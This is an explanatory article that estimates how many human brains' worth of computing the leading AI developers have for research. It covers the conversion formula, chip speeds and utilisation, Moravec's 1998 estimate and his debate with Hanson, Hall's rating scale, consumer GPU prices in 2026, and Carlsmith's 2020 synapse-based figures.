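# How many human brains' worth of computing is available for AI research

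## What a brain-equivalent is and how the count is made

A brain-equivalent is the amount of computing that would suffice, under a stated method, to do what one human brain does in real time. People who study the future of AI have used units like this since the 1990s to put computer hardware on a human scale. They estimate how many operations a second the hardware can perform, then divide by the number they estimate would match one brain. On a central estimate of that number, the five AI developers with the most hardware had roughly two million brain-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. The same chips amount to about 180 million on a low estimate and about 18,000 on a high one. This ten-thousandfold difference is much larger than a year's growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which was 2.6-fold according to *Data Insights*, the bulletin of Epoch AI, a research organisation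 that tracks AI chips.

Forecasters use the count partly to judge whether hardware is holding AI back. The classic forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasised the date at which computers would match the brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) points out the basic objection that hardware does nothing without the right software, which may be very hard to create. Counting brain-equivalents cannot answer that objection, but it can help locate the obstacles, because if the hardware is already ample, those that remain lie in software, training and data. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that one retail gaming card would probably be plenty for human-level AI running at human speed.

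A newer use is to estimate how many autonomous AI researchers a laboratory could run at once on its chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, includes such an estimate.

### The formula and its terms

The whole calculation fits on one line:

> brain-equivalents = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × share used for research ÷ operations per second per brain

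The count covers accelerators, processors that do little except the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and excludes ordinary devices such as phones. The leading families are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do as much raw arithmetic as 50 to 100 iPhones. But a hundred phones on a shared network could not do an H100's work, because they lack its memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its own memory) and its interconnect (the links that carry data between chips). Engineers describe an interconnect by its bandwidth, the data it carries per second, and its latency, or delay.

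Peak speed is the top speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 of these per second and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15. Older writing uses MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which dates from general-purpose processors and converts only loosely into FLOP/s. Some authors prefer to measure communication rather than arithmetic, using TEPS, traversed edges per second, which is how fast a machine follows links in a large graph. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's performance at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

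A chip has several peak speeds, because speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. An H100 peaks at 67 teraFLOP/s with ordinary 32-bit numbers, about 990 with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers. (The jump from 32 to 16 bits is so large because the 16-bit work runs on circuits that do nothing but multiply matrices.)

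NVIDIA's product page lists 3,958 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits, twice the figure above. That number assumes sparsity, meaning that at least two of every four values in a matrix are zero, so the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Training practically never meets this condition, as Construction Physics explains, and a trained model meets it only after an extra pruning step. The count should therefore use the dense figure of 1,979 teraFLOP/s.

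The estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't specify a numerical precision, such as 8-bit or 16-bit. Counting 8-bit rather than 16-bit operations doubles the number of brain-equivalents in any fleet of H100s, and no finding in neuroscience shows which count is right.

Companies run mixtures of chips, so Epoch AI expresses a fleet in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's dense 8-bit peak speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, so multiplying a fleet's H100e by that figure gives its total peak speed.

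Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a real workload achieves. One limit on it is how fast a chip can read from memory. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 terabytes from memory in that time, so it needs to perform about 590 operations per byte read to reach peak speed. A language model writing for a single user performs about two, since each 8-bit parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that each parameter read from memory is used for all of them. Waiting for other chips, hardware failures and idle time reduce utilisation further.

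Estimates of utilisation differ in what they measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how many chips China's AI workloads would require. It assumed that inference chips in service are busy 40 to 70 per cent of the time and that 10 to 30 per cent of the national fleet is operating at any moment. These ranges rest on conversations and received wisdom, and they don't account for busy chips running below peak speed. If chips are busy 60 per cent of the time and reach half their peak speed when busy, utilisation is 30 per cent. That is a fair working figure, though a given fleet's utilisation could easily be half as much or nearly double.

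Even careful models of performance can be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once, accounting for memory and traffic between chips. When Epoch AI checked the index against the Chinese model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the throughput the index implied, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

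Research compute covers experiments, data generation and training, but not serving customers. The share used for research depends on how a company divides its chips between training and inference. Training uses data to adjust a model's parameters. Inference runs the finished model, which reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Some inference also counts as research compute, such as when a laboratory has one model write the training data for the next.

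Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible based on models of how brain cells signal to one another. This report uses 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP/s as the low, central and high figures for one brain, which is the divisor in the count.

### One chip, worked through

An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, and at 30 per cent utilisation it delivers 5.9 × 10^14. At the central figure of 10^15 operations per second per brain, that is about 0.6 of a brain, so multiplying a number of H100e by 0.6 converts it to brain-equivalents. At 10^13, the same chip equals about 60 brains. At 10^17, it equals 0.006 of a brain, and matching one brain takes about 170 chips.

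Brain counts from other sources often need rescaling because they assume a different amount of computing per brain. *A Person of Compute* (geohot, 2023) set one person at 20 petaFLOP/s, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and applied this to the cluster that trained the language model LLaMA. A cluster is a group of accelerators networked to work on one job. This one had 2,048 of Nvidia's older A100 chips with a combined peak of 639 petaFLOP/s, which made 32 people on geohot's figure. On the central figure of 1 petaFLOP/s per brain, the same cluster makes 639 brains at peak speed, or about 190 at 30 per cent utilisation.

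A brain-equivalent is a rate, so comparing it with a training run, which is measured in total operations, requires multiplying it by time. Construction Physics gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for training OpenAI's GPT-4. One brain at 10^15 operations per second would need about 670 years to perform that many. *On AI and Compute* discusses a milestone that Carey, another writer on AI forecasting, considered important: a project with as much computing as running a human brain for 18 years. On the central figure, this is about 5.7 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-4's training used about 37 times as many. Having enough hardware to run a brain's worth of computing is therefore a much easier condition to meet than having enough to train a system that uses it well.

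### What "equivalent" can mean

The same chips count as very different numbers of brains depending on whether a brain-equivalent is defined as the computing needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms, match its performance on tasks, or produce the same amount of work.

The computing power needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms depends on how much detail the simulation keeps. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from keeping only what affects the signals that cells send each other. If every neuron needed its own deep neural network to reproduce its behaviour, the requirement might rise to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 10^21 FLOP/s per brain and 30 per cent utilisation, all those chips together would simulate 12 brains.

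Matching the brain's performance on tasks is a looser requirement, because the machine can work in a quite different way. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, the same 20 million H100e come to 12 million brains. Carlsmith explains the 10^15 figure by comparing it to the number of bricks needed to bridge a river. If an existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is made of steel, it has no obvious equivalent in bricks, and one can only ask how many bricks would do the same job. Similarly, 10^15 is a budget that probably suffices, not a measurement of the brain or a minimum. The chips might hold many more than 12 million brains with better algorithms, but they hold none without the right software, so the count is best read as a measure of capacity.

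A count by work done divides what the chips accomplish with existing models by what a person accomplishes in the same time, so it doesn't need the brain figure. The chips can look very good on speed. NVIDIA cites a benchmark in which H100s serve the open model GPT-OSS-120B at 66 tokens a second to each user, or about 50 English words. Poor quality can cancel out this advantage. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). More chips do not obviously add up to a worker on a job where the models fall short, though a single chip might replace several people on a job the models do well.

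The hardware term can also vary. AI 2027 bases its calculation for research agents on memory bandwidth rather than peak operations, which makes sense because a chip running a language model is often limited by how fast it can read from memory. A count of workers may therefore grow at a different rate from a count of brains, even when both cover the same chips.

### What "available" can mean

In the widest sense, "available" computing is all the computing that exists. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, since chips take weeks or months to install. The running chips are also spread across many clusters, and a job that needs many chips at once needs them in one cluster. The largest systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had more than 100,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s equals about 60,000 brains on the central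 figure, a small part of the world total.

AI laboratories can use only some of the computing that exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing available to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 3.6 million brains. Ownership is a poor guide to what a laboratory can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, and Google owns far more than its laboratory can use because it rents much of its hardware to other firms or puts it to other internal uses (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026).

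The amount of computing the laboratories use for research is smaller still, and outsiders know less about it. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. If all five developers used the same share, research and training would take about 3.1 million H100e, or 1.8 million brains. This estimate extrapolates from one company and may be somewhat low, because Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training.

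The split is also a business decision, since a laboratory that controls its own chips can move them from serving customers to running experiments if it gives up the revenue they were earning. The five developers now use 1.8 million brains' worth of computing for research, and could use closer to 3.6 million if research became worth more to them than serving customers.

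## Moravec's 1998 estimate and the one-MIPS computers of early AI research

AI researchers have only recently had millions of brains' worth of hardware. Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a typical AI program between 1960 and 1990 had about a hundred-millionth of a brain's computing power. He took up the question in the early 1970s, when his laboratory's mainframe proved far too slow for simple stereoscopic vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he disagreed with his adviser John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

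Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose over the years. In 1974 he compared the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he worked from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13. In 1998 he scaled up by volume instead and got 10^14.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina because neuroscientists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each carries signals about one patch of the image, showing where brightness changes across space (an edge) or over time (motion). The retina handles about ten such images a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The human brain,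 at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. So:

> retina = 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS
>
> brain = 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's brain-to-retina volume ratio of 100,000 is rough. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If its area were a full square centimetre, the brain would have 30,000 times its volume, so a ratio of 100,000 implies a retina about a third of that area.

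If one instruction counts as one operation, Moravec's estimate for the brain is a tenth of the central figure of 10^15 operations per second, so any fleet of computers equals ten times as many brains under his estimate. His figure is for matching the brain's performance, not simulating its cells. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron that can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

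One of Moravec's two checks on his estimate compared the brain's memory with its speed. If each of its 100 trillion synapses stores a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate. Computers had kept about the same ratio throughout their history. But the byte per synapse was a guess, and he attributed the ratio in computers to what suits human users.

Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so Deep Blue played chess like an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were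 so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible, so the comparison is weak support for his estimate.

### Neurons, spikes or volume

The journal that published the paper also ran readers' comments with Moravec's replies, as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is a poor sample of the brain because it is highly optimised, has a stereotyped structure, and has to be flat to work. He argued that the cortex, a dense three-dimensional network, may pack in much more computing.

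Sandberg also preferred to scale by neuron count, because tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by this ratio gives 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, so Moravec's figure of 10^8 would be ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg concluded instead that it might be ten to a hundred times too small.

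Sandberg reached a higher number by separately counting nerve signals. This count divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons, with each column linked to 1 per cent of the others, for a total of 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second per link and one instruction per spike, the brain would need 10^10 MIPS, or 10^16 operations per second, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure and ten times the central estimate.

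Moravec replied that volume is a far better guide than the number of neurons. Two small neurons take about the same resources to build as one twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He also rejected counting spikes, because the same number of switching events can yield very different amounts of useful computation depending on how the circuit is arranged. He was unsure whether the retina is typical of the brain. His brain figure is too high if the retina's importance and its need to be thin and transparent made it unusually dense in computing, but too low if freedom from those constraints let the rest of the brain evolve better designs.

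His argument explains why counting cells could mislead, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But it doesn't show that a cubic millimetre of cortex does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina, and the whole estimate depends on that. The methods in this exchange give estimates from 10^12 to 10^16 operations per second, a ten-thousandfold range as wide as the one Carlsmith arrived at two decades later.

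### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec used his estimate to explain why AI had disappointed. Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by his account the machine running a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS. Each new generation of researchers bought a cheaper computer of about the same speed:

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
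|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | Digital's PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | Digital's PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Digital's VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

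By Moravec's estimate, a 1-MIPS computer has a hundred-millionth of the computing power of a human brain. On the central estimate it has a billionth, and even on the low estimate of 10^13 it has only a ten-millionth. Moravec rated such machines below insects. He thought 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line in live video, but that following a road took 100 MIPS.

Limited funding was the main reason early AI researchers used such slow computers. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government funded AI partly to guard against another surprise, but it paid for medium-sized computers, not the largest. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories spent the 1970s on ageing equipment. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but many more research groups had to share it. Moravec also blamed habit, since many researchers still believed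 that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

Moravec's explanations leave it unclear how much the field's total computing grew. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the money available fell as fast as computing became cheaper. If that describes the whole field's budget, total computing barely grew. But according to *The big freeze* (1998), the caption to a chart from the same book, the gains in efficiency went into a growing number of machines. In that case, total computing grew with the number of machines, even though no single program benefited. Moravec didn't say how many machines there were.

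*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) provides a partial check on the plateau by estimating the computing used to train notable AI systems. For the 19 systems dating from 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, which comes to roughly 120,000-fold growth over thirty years. This need not contradict Moravec, because researchers could have kept up with the entire trend by running their programs for longer. On the trend line, a system of 1960 needed about 700,000 operations, which a 1-MIPS machine can do in under a second. A system of 1990 needed about 8 × 10^10, which would take the same machine about a day.

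The plateau ended after 1990, when computers could hardly get any cheaper and hardware improvements went into speed instead. Individual AI programs had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec pointed out that machines had begun to read text, recognise speech and drive across country in those years. The timing fits his view that hardware had been holding AI back, but better learning methods arrived in the same period, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from faster computers.

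### Whose computer sets the pace

Moravec's central claim was that AI improves as quickly as researchers' hardware does. The economist Robin Hanson asked which researchers he meant. If progress depends on the median researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the most powerful computer anyone in AI can use, thirty years of 1-MIPS workstations are weak evidence for his claim, and Moravec needed to show how powerful the largest machines had been.

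Moravec answered that AI researchers had no supercomputers outside a few areas such as chess. Most of the few that existed were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and several decades of AI's computer budgets combined would not have bought a serious one. He agreed that confiscating the equipment of 99 per cent of AI sites and giving it to the other 1 per cent would have multiplied the computing at each remaining site by a hundred, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. But he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that the remaining researchers would still have ten times as much money each, since a tenth of the funding would be shared among a hundredth of the people.

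Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given 100 teraops overnight (10^14 operations per second, his estimate for one human brain). He maintained only that computing set the pace of progress under the conditions of the time, and he expected commercial competition to find the best trade-off between faster computers and more researchers, which he called "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

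Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of evidence. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by speed, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Moravec replied that these researchers had been wrong to think they could skim intelligence off the surface of conscious thought, and that intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. He thereby conceded a good deal to Hanson, because faster computers alone do not supply the knowledge.

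A few days later Moravec put his intuition into a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation, which provides 100 MIPS in year 1. The price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS on a single researcher's machine. He then fired researchers and gave their computing money to those who remained:

| Researchers | Computing money for each, per year | Year each has one brain (Moravec's figure) | Researcher-years worked by then |
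|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 | 140 |

Firing 99 per cent of the field gains six years. Moravec reallocated only the computing money, but spending the saved salaries on computers too would at most double the power of each remaining researcher's machine again, which would gain no more than another year. The last column, which multiplies researchers by years, shows that the ten remaining researchers would have 140 researcher-years to make the same discoveries, compared with 20,000 for the full field. Moravec didn't believe they could do it, because he saw AI as a search by trial and error in which luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

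Total computing is the same in all four scenarios because each has a budget of $100 million a year. In year 1 it is 100,000 MIPS, which is a thousandth of a brain by Moravec's figure and a ten-thousandth by the central estimate. The total would reach one brain by Moravec's figure after about ten years, well before any single researcher had that much. The model therefore makes progress depend on the size of each machine and the number of people, and the total is not very informative unless one knows how the field divides it.

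Hanson called this the start of a model. To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many trials success requires, what each trial costs and how the number of trials varies with the number of researchers. It would be even better to have what economists call a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any combination of computing and researchers. A funder could use it to work out the best plan. Hanson noted that if adding workers never brought diminishing returns, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers as soon as hardware became cheap enough.

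Economists have since tried to supply the formula. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats computing as capital and the number of people in AI-related occupations as labour. It combines them in the standard Cobb–Douglas form, in which a 1 per cent increase in either input raises output by a fixed percentage. This form assumes how well one input can replace the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that substitutability. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how each firm's ratio of research computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

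Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on the unit they used for computing. The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing was 2.58 when they counted raw operations, and any value above 1 means that each can largely replace the other. It was about zero when they counted experiments near the size of a firm's largest models, which means that more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing, in effect assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

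Whether brain-equivalents are a good unit for measuring research capacity depends on what drives research. If raw operations do, more brain-equivalents mean more capacity. But if research depends on large experiments, a laboratory could double its brain-equivalents and still be unable to run more experiments, because each one needs more computing as the best models grow.

Computing can now also replace researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the use of hardware to run copies of an AI model that do research tasks, and leaves the computing needed for experiments to later work. A complete production function would have to include both uses, which compete for the same chips.

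### The Connection Machine and Deep Blue

Hanson had suggested that AI researchers did have powerful computers before 1990, and named the Connection Machine, a parallel computer made by Thinking Machines. Several AI laboratories received a CM-2, a version with 4,096 small processors. Moravec had spent a sabbatical at the company in 1992 trying to run a robot mapping program on one. The program had to repeatedly align two grids of data, and the links between processors were slow. He tried half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work, or roughly 0.01 MIPS per processor. Two of his desktop workstations, at 20 MIPS each, would have done as well.

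The CM-2 was very good at problems that fit neatly on a grid, but Moravec's program didn't. He reported that other users had the same trouble and that the machines in AI laboratories saw little use. The CM-2's successor, the CM-5, had a more flexible network but cost at least a few million dollars, too much for any AI project he knew of. Counting either machine's processors would have greatly overstated the computing available to AI research.

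According to Moravec, specialised vision computers had failed for a different reason. Each took about five years to become usable, and by then a general-purpose machine offered the same power more cheaply. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect at the networking company Netrix, accepted the pattern but offered Deep Blue as a counter-example. Deep Blue paired an ordinary 32-processor computer with 256 chips designed only to evaluate chess positions. Its general-purpose processors alone provided 1,000 MIPS, and the special chips made it about 3,000 times as powerful for chess.

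Clemmensen proposed replacing Deep Blue's chess chips with ones that could be reprogrammed for other work. He guessed that a $20 part could hold one chess evaluator, so 256 would add less than $6,000 to the price of a desktop computer. His conclusion that the hardware for human-level AI already existed didn't follow, even if he was right about the parts. Deep Blue's rated computing power at chess was only a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, or 0.003 of a brain on the central figure, and there was no evidence that reprogrammed chips would be as effective outside chess.

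The rating also applies only to chess. As *AI's Sudden Boil* explains, Moravec rated a special-purpose chess machine by the slowest general-purpose computer that could imitate it, and an ordinary computer must be very fast to imitate a chess chip. He thought general machines were usually better for research, even at ten times the cost, because the task keeps changing. Modern AI accelerators partly avoid this problem, since the matrix arithmetic they specialise in is useful for almost any neural network.

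### Hall's scale and the price of a brain today

By the 2000s the rival estimates were far enough apart that the engineer J. Storrs Hall put them on a common scale. Hall's unit, as he explained in a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, was the "human equivalent processing power", and he gave each machine or estimate a rating equal to the exponent of 10 in its operations per second:

| Estimate | Rating | How Hall arrived at it | Share of the central figure (10^15) |
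|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | 11 | Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, insisted that existing computers were adequate, so Hall used a top-end PC of about 2007 | 0.0001 |
| Moravec | 13.5 | Midway between the 13 and 14 in Moravec's books | 0.03 |
| Kurzweil | 16 | 10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections × 100 firings a second gives 17, less 1 because the brain never runs flat out | 10 |

Hall attributed the gap to different assumptions about what the hardware has to do. Kurzweil thought engineers would have to copy the brain's circuits at the level of neurons, while Moravec thought better algorithms could allow shortcuts. The highest and lowest ratings differ by a factor of 100,000. Hall's best guess was Moravec's figure, and in 2007 he expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 around 2020.

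Graphics processors proved that forecast wrong within two years. By 2009 a card costing about $500 could do a couple of trillion operations a second, and Hall said a Moravec-level machine was within a hobbyist's reach. At that speed, such a machine would have needed about 16 cards, costing $8,000 in total.

Moravec forecast that a $1,000 home computer would reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, before 2030. NVIDIA lists the peak speed of its RTX 5080 gaming card as 112.6 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The card went on sale in January 2025 at $999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. On peak speed, the forecast came true about five years early, though the price doesn't include the computer that the card plugs into.

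Peak speed overstates the card's performance in this comparison, though, because Moravec took his MIPS ratings from benchmarks meant to reflect what most programs achieve. At 30 per cent utilisation, the RTX 5080 delivers about 34 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a third of the target, and about 135 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which is still above the target.

Prices have since moved the wrong way. The RTX 5080 had reached $2,000 by late October 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, partly because memory makers had turned production over to AI data centres. The cheapest RTX 5090 in *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cost $6,599, more than three times its launch price. A better bargain was the RTX 5070 Ti, on sale for $1,199 in *Grab this $1199 Asus Prime RTX 5070 Ti* (Tom's Hardware,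 2026). At 8 bits and 30 per cent utilisation, these prices work out as follows:

| Card | List price | Price in autumn 2026 | 8-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | Cost of one Moravec brain (10^14) | Cost of one central-figure brain (10^15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 Ti | $749 | $1,199 | 352 | $1,100 | $11,000 |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $1,999 | 450 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $6,599 | 838 | $2,600 | $26,000 |

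At list prices, the computing power Moravec estimated for one brain would cost $700 to $800 on any of the three cards. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so his $1,000 is worth about $2,000 today, and the two cheaper cards still meet his target if his estimate for the brain is used. If the central figure is used instead, cheap brain-scale hardware is not yet available.

Moravec was less accurate about who would buy the hardware. In 1998 he thought it unlikely that anyone would use a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person, so AI research would have to wait for affordable machines. A reader, David Villa, countered that if $20 million came close to buying human-level intelligence, a little more might buy a machine that exceeded it and started a process of self-improvement. Moravec answered that this would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and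 that too few people saw a need for it. AI companies did spend the money, without waiting for home computers. At peak speed, the cluster that trained LLaMA equaled about 6,400 brains by Moravec's estimate, some two years before the RTX 5080 went on sale.

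## How many operations per second a brain is worth: Carlsmith's 2020 report

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) arrived at the central figure of 10^15 operations per second, ten times Moravec's estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, did the work for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making foundation that wanted to know when AI might match people at various tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists, and tried four methods of estimating the brain's computing power.

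Carlsmith looked for a speed at which a computer could perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week or answering a set of competition mathematics problems in six hours. He assumed that the computer had all the memory and bandwidth it needed, so his figures cover only arithmetic.

Neuroscience provides little evidence for any answer. Researchers can't reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living animal, and they don't know what task most circuits perform. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith also warned that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured lower figures.

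### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes down a long fibre that meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can release a chemical that makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. Carlsmith's simplifying idea was that what happens inside a cell affects the brain's performance only through the signals it sends to other cells, so a model can leave out most of a cell's chemistry if it gets those signals right.

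The cost of the synapses is then a product of three numbers:

> operations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike
>
> low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13
>
> high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The number of synapses comes from about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. The experts tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes a second, and many older estimates assumed 100. Carlsmith chose a lower range because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, and that 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings probably overstate the average because they tend to pick up active cells. On one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary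 visual cortex hardly fire. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise to 10^18 operations per second.

In the simplest model, each spike adds a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, to the receiving neuron's voltage, so each spike takes one operation, an addition. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates of the information stored at a synapse are about five bits or fewer. His guess is a reason to rate chips by their 8-bit speed.

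The high figure of 100 operations leaves room for complications. The effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this and at least 10 more for learning. Learning is one of the largest uncertainties, because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. The standard learning method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network, and simple rules for strengthening or weakening a synapse take three to five operations per update. Both fit easily within 100 operations. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out of a neuron, and it has far more of these than synapses.

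Carlsmith thought the brain's other signals would add little to the computation needed to model it. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses about 3 per cent as much energy. Neuropeptides, a class of larger signalling molecules, spread slowly, and a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them. Electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, are harder to dismiss. If a model updated them every millisecond and ordinary synapses only once a second, electrical synapses would have to be a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones to avoid accounting for most of the computation. He left them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor.

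The estimate stays low largely because it counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Compute estimates for many brain simulations count them at every time step instead. At 1,000 steps a second and one operation per step, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second, before allowing for complications. Counting only spikes makes sense if nothing changes at a synapse between them, but nobody has shown that this is true of learning.

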